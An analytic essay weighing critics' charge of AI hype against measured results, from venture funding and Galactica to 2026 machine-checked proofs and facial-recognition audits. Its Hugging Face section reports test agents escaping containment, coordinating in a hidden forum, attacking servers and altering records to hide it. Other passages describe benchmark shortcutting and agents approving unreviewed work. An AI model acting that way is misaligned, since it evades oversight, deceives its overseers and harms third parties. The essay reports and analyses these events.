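Bender reports that AI firms received 64 per cent of the money invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2025. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and need a few huge successes, so a story about AI transforming every industry suits them better than one about a decent transcription program. The founders of a small academic group called Hype Studies told Hendrix that hype also needs people to spread it. Journalists who repeat a chief executive's boast get clicks, and politicians get to look forward-thinking. Managers who believe the pitch then press it on their staff, and some use it as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted.

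Investment alone doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated. Bender and Hanna date the start of the current boom to an auction in December 2012, when Google paid $44 million for a company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two students. The company had no product, only a paper, but the program described in it had an error rate of about 15 per cent in that year's leading image-recognition contest, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Google therefore had evidence that the method worked, and the method became the basis of nearly everything now sold as AI. Exaggeration has also hurt the field. Official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 found much enthusiasm and poor results, and research funding collapsed after each.

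Firms can also benefit when the public treats software as an agent, because the software may then get the blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why computers make responsibility hard to trace. Many people contribute to any system, software licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. Talk of machines that decide and make mistakes makes responsibility even harder to trace. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada denied liability after its chatbot gave a bereaved customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay.

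Governments can do the same. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if the decisions need judgement, elected officials are avoiding making it themselves. Sometimes a person gets the blame instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the safety driver or nurse who takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so shields the organisation that built or bought it.

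Describing software as an agent can shift blame away from its maker, but it doesn't have to. The law often holds owners responsible when their dogs bite people, without denying that the dogs did the biting. Similarly, a safety researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers is usually accusing the developer of building something it can't control. The developer escapes blame when courts or newspapers stop asking who is responsible for the software.

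### Checking a claim

Bender and Hanna suggest asking of any AI product what exactly it automates, how its makers built it, whose labour went into it and whether those workers were paid fairly. They also suggest asking how the makers evaluated it and whether the test resembles the real task, as well as who benefits, who suffers and what recourse those people have.

Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues give a more technical list in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They complain that debates on AI ethics and regulation usually assume that the systems work, and they sort failures from a database of documented cases into four groups. In the first, the task is impossible in principle or in practice, such as recognising a criminal from a photograph of a face. In the second, engineers design or implement the system badly or leave out safety features. In the third, the system breaks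 down after release, whether in ordinary use, under deliberate attack or when users do something unexpected. In the fourth, sellers falsify, overstate or misrepresent what the system does, which Bender thinks makes all the other failures more dangerous.

Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022, is a good test case because Meta made specific claims about it. Meta said the model could summarize papers, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins.

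Bender and Hanna's opening question exposes a difficulty because it covers several different tasks. Someone summarizing a paper already has the source, while someone writing an encyclopedia article has to find and judge sources. Meta's team trained the model on some 48 million papers and other scientific texts, so the labour was largely that of scientists who had written for other purposes. The training taught the model to continue scientific text, and nothing in the system checked whether a reference existed.

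Meta's researchers reported that it scored 20.4 per cent on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, well above the 8.8 per cent of a much larger Google model. That was a respectable research result, but a program that fails four problems in five doesn't "solve math problems" in the sense a student would understand. Even a high score would have been little evidence that its articles were true. Bender and Hanna make the same objection to Google's claim that its medical model, Med-PaLM, had passed a licensing exam. Google had used multiple-choice questions in the style of the exam, and they point out in *Beyond the Hype* that Google's own head of health AI said he wouldn't want the system in his family's care.

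Galactica brought attention to Meta's research laboratory, but it put at risk readers who trusted its invented citations and scientists whose names it attached to papers they had never written. Their only recourse was public complaint, which worked in this case. Researchers shared examples of fabrications, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

By Raji and colleagues' list, Meta's system was given possible tasks but failed in three other ways. It was designed with no way of checking its references, and after its release users got it to produce toxic content in academic prose. The worst failure was in communication. Meta's website warned people never to follow a language model's advice without verification, but the list of tasks it advertised invited them to do just that. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references, as a general conversation program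 with a warning about wrong answers, and the public loved it. The checklist is for judging a claim about a product at a given moment. Nobody could have used it in 2022 to predict which of the two kinds of program would matter, or that later chatbots would search for their sources.

### Objections

Many people in the industry believe what they say, so their claims are not a sales trick. Bender and Hanna partly concede this, writing that sellers sometimes seem to believe their own marketing and that what matters is whether it sells. On this reading, the word "con" in their book's title claims more than their argument needs, because it implies deliberate deception. People who study hype also disagree about whether it is deliberate. In Hendrix's interview, Marché Arends, a journalist who investigates the companies that recruit African workers to train language models, treats hype as a tool that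 the powerful use for ideological control. The political scientist Jascha Bareis wonders whether the people who amplify hype even understand what they are taking part in. Bareis's view explains more, but it makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

Many who warn of catastrophe want the product withdrawn, which also counts against the theory that their warnings are advertising. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), ask governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Hanna told KQED that the pessimists aren't against building AI, and gave as an example the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of two endings kills everyone, who she said works at OpenAI. That author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned a year before he published it. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to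 cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Advertising no more explains his warning than it explains Hinton's, although, as a critic could reply, the warning may have the side effect of making OpenAI look formidable.

Blix and Glimmer raise a different objection, from the left, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They agree that there is plenty of hype and that people should correct it. But they define hype more narrowly than Bender and Hanna, as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and they argue that calling something hype is therefore a technical complaint about what is really a political project. For example, the US State Department uses AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel over things they have written. If its aim is to frighten people into silence, wrong matches serve that aim as well as right ones, because they leave nobody feeling safe.

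Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages is the most developed. The claim "AI will replace your staff" is an advertisement to investors and a threat to the staff. An employer who can plausibly replace people can pay them less, even if the replacement is worse. They compare AI to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over the middle of their markets by being much cheaper, though somewhat worse. In a review on Scroll.in, the media scholar Luke Munn similarly concludes that AI "doesn't need to work for it to work".

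Bender and Hanna reply partly that they say this already. Hanna says that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025) records her describing people who lose their jobs and return as gig workers, and unions that have won contract clauses on AI. In the same piece, Bender adds that laws protecting the right to organise are an important form of AI regulation. Another reply is that exposing exaggeration helps unions bargain, because a threat of replacement is weaker when the union knows that the software can't do the work. How much this helps depends on the trade. If customers would notice bad work and leave, the employer is bluffing. Translators now get offers to correct machine output for less money, which suggests that enough customers in their trade stay.

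### A milder scepticism

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the same forecasts without accusing anyone of a con. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. Their main point is that progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A hospital can't use a better model until someone has turned it into a tool, tested it on patients, satisfied regulators and retrained the staff. American factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them.

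Narayanan and Kapoor share Bender and Hanna's dislike of claims that AI is inevitable and of treating AI as an agent that decides its own future. But they accept that the methods are advancing quickly, and they expect AI eventually to do a great deal of work, with many people employed to supervise it. They think AI is a meaningful category, and in an earlier book they defined it partly by whether a system's behaviour emerges from data or is written into the code. Bender sides with Ali Alkhatib, who criticises that approach and defines AI as an ideological project to move authority from individuals to centralised power. By his definition, a system can work perfectly and still deserve opposition, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know what it does and who controls it.

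Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on the comparison with older technologies, but electricity needed wires and new buildings, while a chatbot runs on a phone that people already own. They answer that people can try a tool quickly but are slow to reorganise work around it. That answer would fail if AI systems became able to do most of the reorganising themselves.

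## Do measured results support the charge of hype?

MIT Technology Review published Gebru and Bender's essay "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype" in September 2026. Since late April, Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Mythos found software flaws better than most security experts, OpenAI's programs had broken into Hugging Face's servers, both companies had announced mathematical breakthroughs, and Coxon had resigned with his warning. Gebru and Bender ask whether these were great advances or marketing, and answer that experts who looked closely found a very different story from the press releases. They claim that companies overstate what their systems can do, that phrases such as "rogue models" hide the companies' negligence, and that forecasts of a dangerous superintelligence have no scientific basis.

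These claims need separate tests. A program's ability to prove a famous theorem has no bearing on who should pay when it breaks into someone's computer, and neither the proof nor the break-in shows when superintelligence will arrive.

### Theorems that a computer can check

Mathematics is one of the essay's main examples, and it is also the field in which outsiders can best check a company's claim. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which came out two weeks before the essay, presents a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. An internal OpenAI system proved that the equations allow a smooth flow to break down after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers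 $1 million for each.

OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or a language model writes out the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument, and a checking program rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. The model can fail thousands of times, because only the attempt that passes counts. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement as written. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out.

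Gebru and Bender complain about credit and novelty. The dispute over credit involves Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the problem for about a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. In Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), a professor who builds proof software recounts that an OpenAI team took up the problem after "viral Twitter rumors" that Anthropic had solved it. The team spent $15–20 million on computing. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge. OpenAI denied all the allegations, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026).

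Even if Buckmaster is entirely right about OpenAI's behaviour, its proof is no less correct. Novelty does matter when judging a model's ability, because finishing someone else's argument is easier than inventing one. Gebru and Bender report that earlier results from Astra, OpenAI's newest model, astonished mathematicians at first but later seemed to them less new and without any deep intellectual leap.

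A later finding supports the critics' suspicion of rushed announcements. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So the result probably stands, but no computer had checked the proof in the paper, which mathematicians would read to learn why the result is true.

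The essay also cites a statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warn that the technology industry has a strong commercial motive to exaggerate its products' abilities, but the most eminent objectors don't dispute those abilities. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration against the way companies were using their subject. According to ABC Color's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), they acknowledged that language models had improved drastically within months and now solve important problems. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, 2026). The medallists argue that a solved problem matters mainly because somebody has come to understand something,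 and that a flood of statements certified as true or false could drown that understanding. In October OpenAI released some 700 mathematical documents at once. The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), which a group of worried mathematicians had launched a month earlier, called the release "a demonstration of power".

The essay's judgement on mathematics lasted about two months. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians have a standard way of extending to nearly every complex number s (a number with a real part and an imaginary part). The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros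 determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. If Riemann was right, the error is smaller than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x above about 2,700. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis, and made sure that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. They also ran it through several independently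 written checking programs. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work and found no errors. On the day of the announcement, it emerged that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a 900-page draft proof made without AI. His colleagues are still working through it.

Nobody fully understands the machine-checked proof, including Alpöge. He steered the work towards an approach he knew, but Claude supplied steps that were beyond him. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cautions that the proof is too long and rough for anyone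 to say yet whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for. The critics may therefore still be right that the systems produce little insight. But Anthropic did not overstate what its system had done here, even though the company floated on the Nasdaq in the same week and the announcement was superb advertising.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is a more mixed case. On 26 October the company said that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound, but it withheld the 1,147-page written proof. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean, but said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist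 Edward Witten calls the result a very important milestone, but says that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s and that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The harder half of the Millennium Prize problem remains open, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", so a reader who saw only a headline about AI and a Millennium problem would have overestimated what had been proved.

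### Scores, and work without a checker

Gebru and Bender can reply that answers in mathematics are easy to check. If that explains the success, skill at theorems is a poor guide to work that is harder to check. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that beat people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail questions for primary-school children. They may answer a question perfectly and then struggle when it is reworded, or write a confident summary of a book that doesn't exist.

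Test scores are also easier to inflate than proofs. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to most of the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3, it scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had probably used a different version and more computing power, so its figure may have been accurate, but customers couldn't buy the system it had tested. Models have since scored far higher, so the episode is weak evidence of what they can do now, but it is a reason for caution about scores that only the seller can reproduce.

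Coding tests have a different weakness. In SWE-bench Verified, a program must repair real faults in public software projects, whose records may contain the repair that a human made later. In 2025 researchers found that some programs had looked up the repair there. A program that does this gets credit for repairing software when it has shown only that it can search for the answer.

At a panel discussion in September 2026, the Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang warned that some evaluators use AI to judge AI, although models tend to favor their own output, according to Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026). In an unpublished study of hers, one agent did a job, another checked it, and the pair ended up approving work that had not been properly reviewed. Rob Reich, a political scientist on the same panel, compared the companies' evaluations of their own models to students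 marking their own exams.

Workplace use is a better test of the sales pitch than any benchmark score. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first four months because its engineers used coding tools so heavily. Al Jazeera's *ما لا يخبرك به العمالقة.. لماذا تتخلى أوبر ومايكروسوفت عن الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* reports that Uber had trouble justifying the cost because it lacked strong evidence that higher spending brought a matching increase in useful features. Microsoft cancelled most of its engineers' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also because of the expense. Neither case shows that the tools don't work, since engineers evidently wanted them and Microsoft had its own competing product to offer. But a manager who was promised cheaper software had not yet received it.

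Controlled studies give a similar picture, though mostly for older tools. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but it made them 19 per cent slower. Afterwards they still believed that it had sped them up by 20 per cent, which is a reason for caution about any survey that asks users how much time they save. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but so many programmers declined to work without AI that it no longer trusted its measurements.

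Customer service suits the tools better. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that about 5,000 support workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and that inexperienced workers gained most. Such gains don't automatically reach the whole economy. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records. The workers said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their time, but the records showed no effect on pay or hours. These results don't fit the claim that AI is useless, and they don't fit what chief executives were already claiming, that it was about to replace most office staff. Late-2026 systems are much stronger, and better studies of them may reach different conclusions.

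Some claims made in 2026 were clearly hype. In January the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents could post, and wrote that humans now shared the planet with a smarter species. More than 1.5 million agents registered within days, by the site's own unverified count. They discussed their consciousness and founded something like a religion. Specialists told reporters that the agents were imitating the social media posts and science fiction in their training data.

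### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face attack?

Six months after Moltbook, a very different group of agents began exchanging messages, and this time they did real damage. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and taken some of its data. Babel's *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни* (2026) reports that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to find out whether OpenAI itself had been harmed, not realising that its own software was responsible. OpenAI had been testing new models in closed environments with reduced safeguards, and some of the tests were too hard. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into several Hugging Face servers within 13 hours. Hugging Face's staff noticed and quickly shut them out, but OpenAI took nearly a week to find the agents and switch them off.

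Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Infobae, they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a hidden forum with more than 70,000 messages, that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, and that a few altered records to conceal it.

Gebru and Bender cite security experts who blame the attack on OpenAI's failure to take basic, established precautions. The professor in Truthout reads OpenAI's own report the same way. The company had switched off safeguards before the test and lacked routine monitoring that could have prevented the attack. An article from the University of Sydney describes the attack as "a gross failure of security governance" rather than an emerging superintelligence. On this view, the models were optimising for a good test result and found security holes in the process. Gebru and Bender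 say OpenAI should be prosecuted for creating malicious software that hacked another company, and that journalists let it avoid blame by writing about models out of control.

Other people who looked at the same reports were frightened by the software. Reich, at Stanford, found the deliberate deception most disturbing. Yang said that researchers already knew models take shortcuts, and that only the scale was new. The physicist Surya Ganguli thought that large groups of models might have properties that a single chatbot lacks, and that the science of such groups barely exists. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) concluded that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. He is not an industry voice, and the regulation he wants would cost the companies money.

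Carelessness explains how the agents got out and why OpenAI took nearly a week to stop them, but not why hundreds of programs cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for, or why some covered their tracks. The Sydney article's explanation, that the models were only trying to pass their test, is probably correct but not very comforting. Safety researchers worry about systems that pursue their assigned goals by means their makers never wanted, whether or not those systems have minds. Google and Meta also reported models that got out of control during tests, so one company's carelessness can't explain all of these cases, although carelessness across the industry might.

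I think the critics are right about responsibility, but they don't need to play down the software to make the point. How much care is reasonable depends on what could go wrong. A laboratory testing a harmless program can be casual about security, but one whose chief executive warns the public about dangerous models can't claim to be surprised when they do something dangerous. Evidence that the agents were capable therefore strengthens the case against OpenAI. The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion even though he considers talk of superintelligence unfounded. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

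Prosecution would be difficult because the main American law on computer crime punishes intentional access without permission, and the published accounts of the attack describe negligence, not a plan by OpenAI's staff to break in. A civil suit looks more promising. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Gebru also wants to hold firms liable under existing laws, according to Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Courts will have to work out how well those laws fit software that nobody told to attack.

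### Forecasts of superintelligence

The third claim is the hardest to test, because the forecasts are about things that haven't happened. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction got the most attention in September. Amodei had earlier put the probability that things would go very badly at 10 to 25 per cent. On 12 September he added that within six to twelve months a misaligned AI might be in a position to take over the entire internet, according to Infobae. That forecast at least has a date, but because he said only that an AI "might be in a position to" do this, he could still say in September 2027 that he was right even if nothing had happened.

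Gebru objects to having the burden of proof placed on her. When she tells reporters that magical machine gods don't exist, they ask how she knows, and she told Duran that she isn't the person they should be asking. Someone who announces an unprecedented machine should indeed give the reasons, and a critic doesn't have to prove it impossible. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) treat the best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, as an "elaborate science fiction scenario". That is a fair description of its form, but *AI 2027* also comes with published models and assumptions behind its dates, and those need a separate reply.

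Surveys of experts give the critics some of their best evidence. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the even chance came only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. Researchers who know how to build these systems evidently have no settled method for predicting what the systems will become. The combined date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

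Forecasts made without a sound method can err in either direction, though, and the recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof came in November. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Anyone reassured by the experts' caution would have been badly wrong on this question. The critics can fairly say that nobody can calculate a date for superintelligence, but that uncertainty doesn't justify confidence that it is far away. Governments can plan for it without knowing the date, as they do for floods.

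The critics' strongest remaining argument is that success at theorems does not mean success at everything, and the Riemann hypothesis illustrates this. Yudkowsky wrote after Alpöge's announcement that it was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Part of its fame among people who worry about AI risk comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine told to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing material. The real proof took about six weeks of collaboration between Claude and a mathematician who chose the approach, and no such disaster followed. It was evidence that the ability had arrived much earlier than most people expected. The Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were only trying to get a good test result, is more relevant evidence about what a system might do in pursuit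 of a goal.

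## Which present harms do the critics point to, and how good is the evidence?

In their Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender list harms that they think deserve the attention extinction gets, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and poor pay for people who label data. The essay contains no figures. The evidence for some of these harms includes laboratory tests and court rulings, but for others it is thinner. A better model would prevent some of the harms, but others could have happened with software as simple as a spreadsheet.

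### Gender Shades

The critics' best-known audit, and still their model of good evidence, is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two photo collections that researchers used for such tests. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other, so a program could do badly on dark skin and still get a high score. They built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing these countries partly because many of their members of parliament are women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru classed the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker.

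In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. The table gives each program's error rate for each group.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

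The two figures people usually quote, 34.7 and 0.8 per cent, come from different programs. The largest gap within one program was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. An error rate of a third is very poor, since tossing a coin would get about half the answers wrong. The overall scores hid these disparities. Microsoft's program was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the people in the collection, accounted for most of its errors.

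The European parliaments published sharper portraits, which might have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were of comparable quality and who had a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women. They wrote that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. None of the companies disclosed that data, so nobody outside them could check.

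*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes a second test on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women while it was promoting face recognition to the police. This contrast suggests that publicly naming companies pushes them to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon in 2017, so it may have been improving as well. In any case, the three companies in the first audit were able to reduce their errors within months.

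### From guessing gender to matching faces

The audit is limited as evidence about policing because it did not test whether software can identify the person in a photograph, which is what police want to know. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that others still needed to test this. Matching software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It can miss a match between two pictures of one person (a false negative), or it can match pictures of two different people (a false positive) and so put an innocent person in jail.

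In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested nearly 200 face-matching programs on more than 18 million photographs and concluded that most performed differently for different demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false negatives depend heavily on photo quality, including whether dark skin is underexposed. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are good, sometimes because the training data contained too few people from one group.

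The industry replies that these are ratios between tiny numbers. In Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the trade body takes an example in which the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1 per cent. It adds that NIST tests any program a developer submits, including early ones that nobody would sell. The second point is fair, but the first overlooks how a search works. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, and the software compares a photograph with N others, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

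1 − (1 − f)^N

If a program compares a face with each of 180,000 photographs separately, and wrongly matches one in ten million pairs of different people, a search has about a 1.8 per cent chance of producing at least one false match. For a group with ten times the error rate, the chance is about 16.5 per cent. NIST cautions that some programs don't search in this way, so a tester has to measure searches directly.

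The British government commissioned such a test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the program British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 real custody photographs. When a volunteer's picture was in the collection and no minimum match score applied, the correct person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. To measure false positives, the testers searched for volunteers whose pictures were not in the collection. At a minimum score of 0.8, the program wrongly offered a candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program found the right person only 91.9 per cent of the time.

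Police could therefore remove most of the bias by accepting fewer matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Some of the lost matches must have been useful, since blurred camera images score lower than a volunteer's portrait, but nobody has published how many. The data regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner calls disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

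The government defends the searches by saying that the software makes no decisions. In the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officials report about 25,000 searches a month and say that a trained operator and an investigator check every match and need other evidence before they act. They have also bought a replacement program that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many innocent people they had questioned.

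### Arrests of the wrong person

In the United States, human checks of face recognition matches have repeatedly failed. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list 14 people whom police arrested after a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the 14 and campaigns against the technology, but the cases are documented with names, dates and court files. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, though the suspect was not visibly pregnant.

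The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, shows how much the harm from facial recognition depends on how police use it. She spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), relaying ABC News, reports that police had searched for the photograph on a fake identity card used by the thief, and wrongly believed that the software had also analysed the banks' camera footage. The police chief at the time later pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person who used it, so the software may have identified the face in the photograph correctly. According to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same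 match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it.

Courts have begun to treat such cases as police misconduct. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective, at this stage, the immunity that often protects American officials from lawsuits. The ruling does not settle who was at fault.

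Police carelessness with face recognition seems to be common. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use it, of which 40 shared records of arrests. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, only 23 had kept enough detail to judge, and 15 of those had arrested people without any independent evidence. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) concludes that institutions are to blame, not the companies selling the software.

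That understates the software's role. It searches millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so any innocent person it finds will look like the suspect. An officer who then compares the two pictures is hardly making an independent check. Neither is a witness who sees that person in a line-up beside strangers who look less like the culprit. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

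It is harder to say whether racial bias in the software caused these arrests. Most of the known victims are Black, which fits the test results. It also fits an earlier investigation, cited in "Gender Shades", which found that American police were more likely to stop African Americans and run searches on their faces. Other victims are white, including Robert Dillon of Florida. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* argues that more such cases could weaken the claim that the technology is biased, and notes that the top-ranked programs now show very small differences between groups. About 18 known arrests are too few to separate the effect of the software from that of police practice.

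### Benefits and fraud

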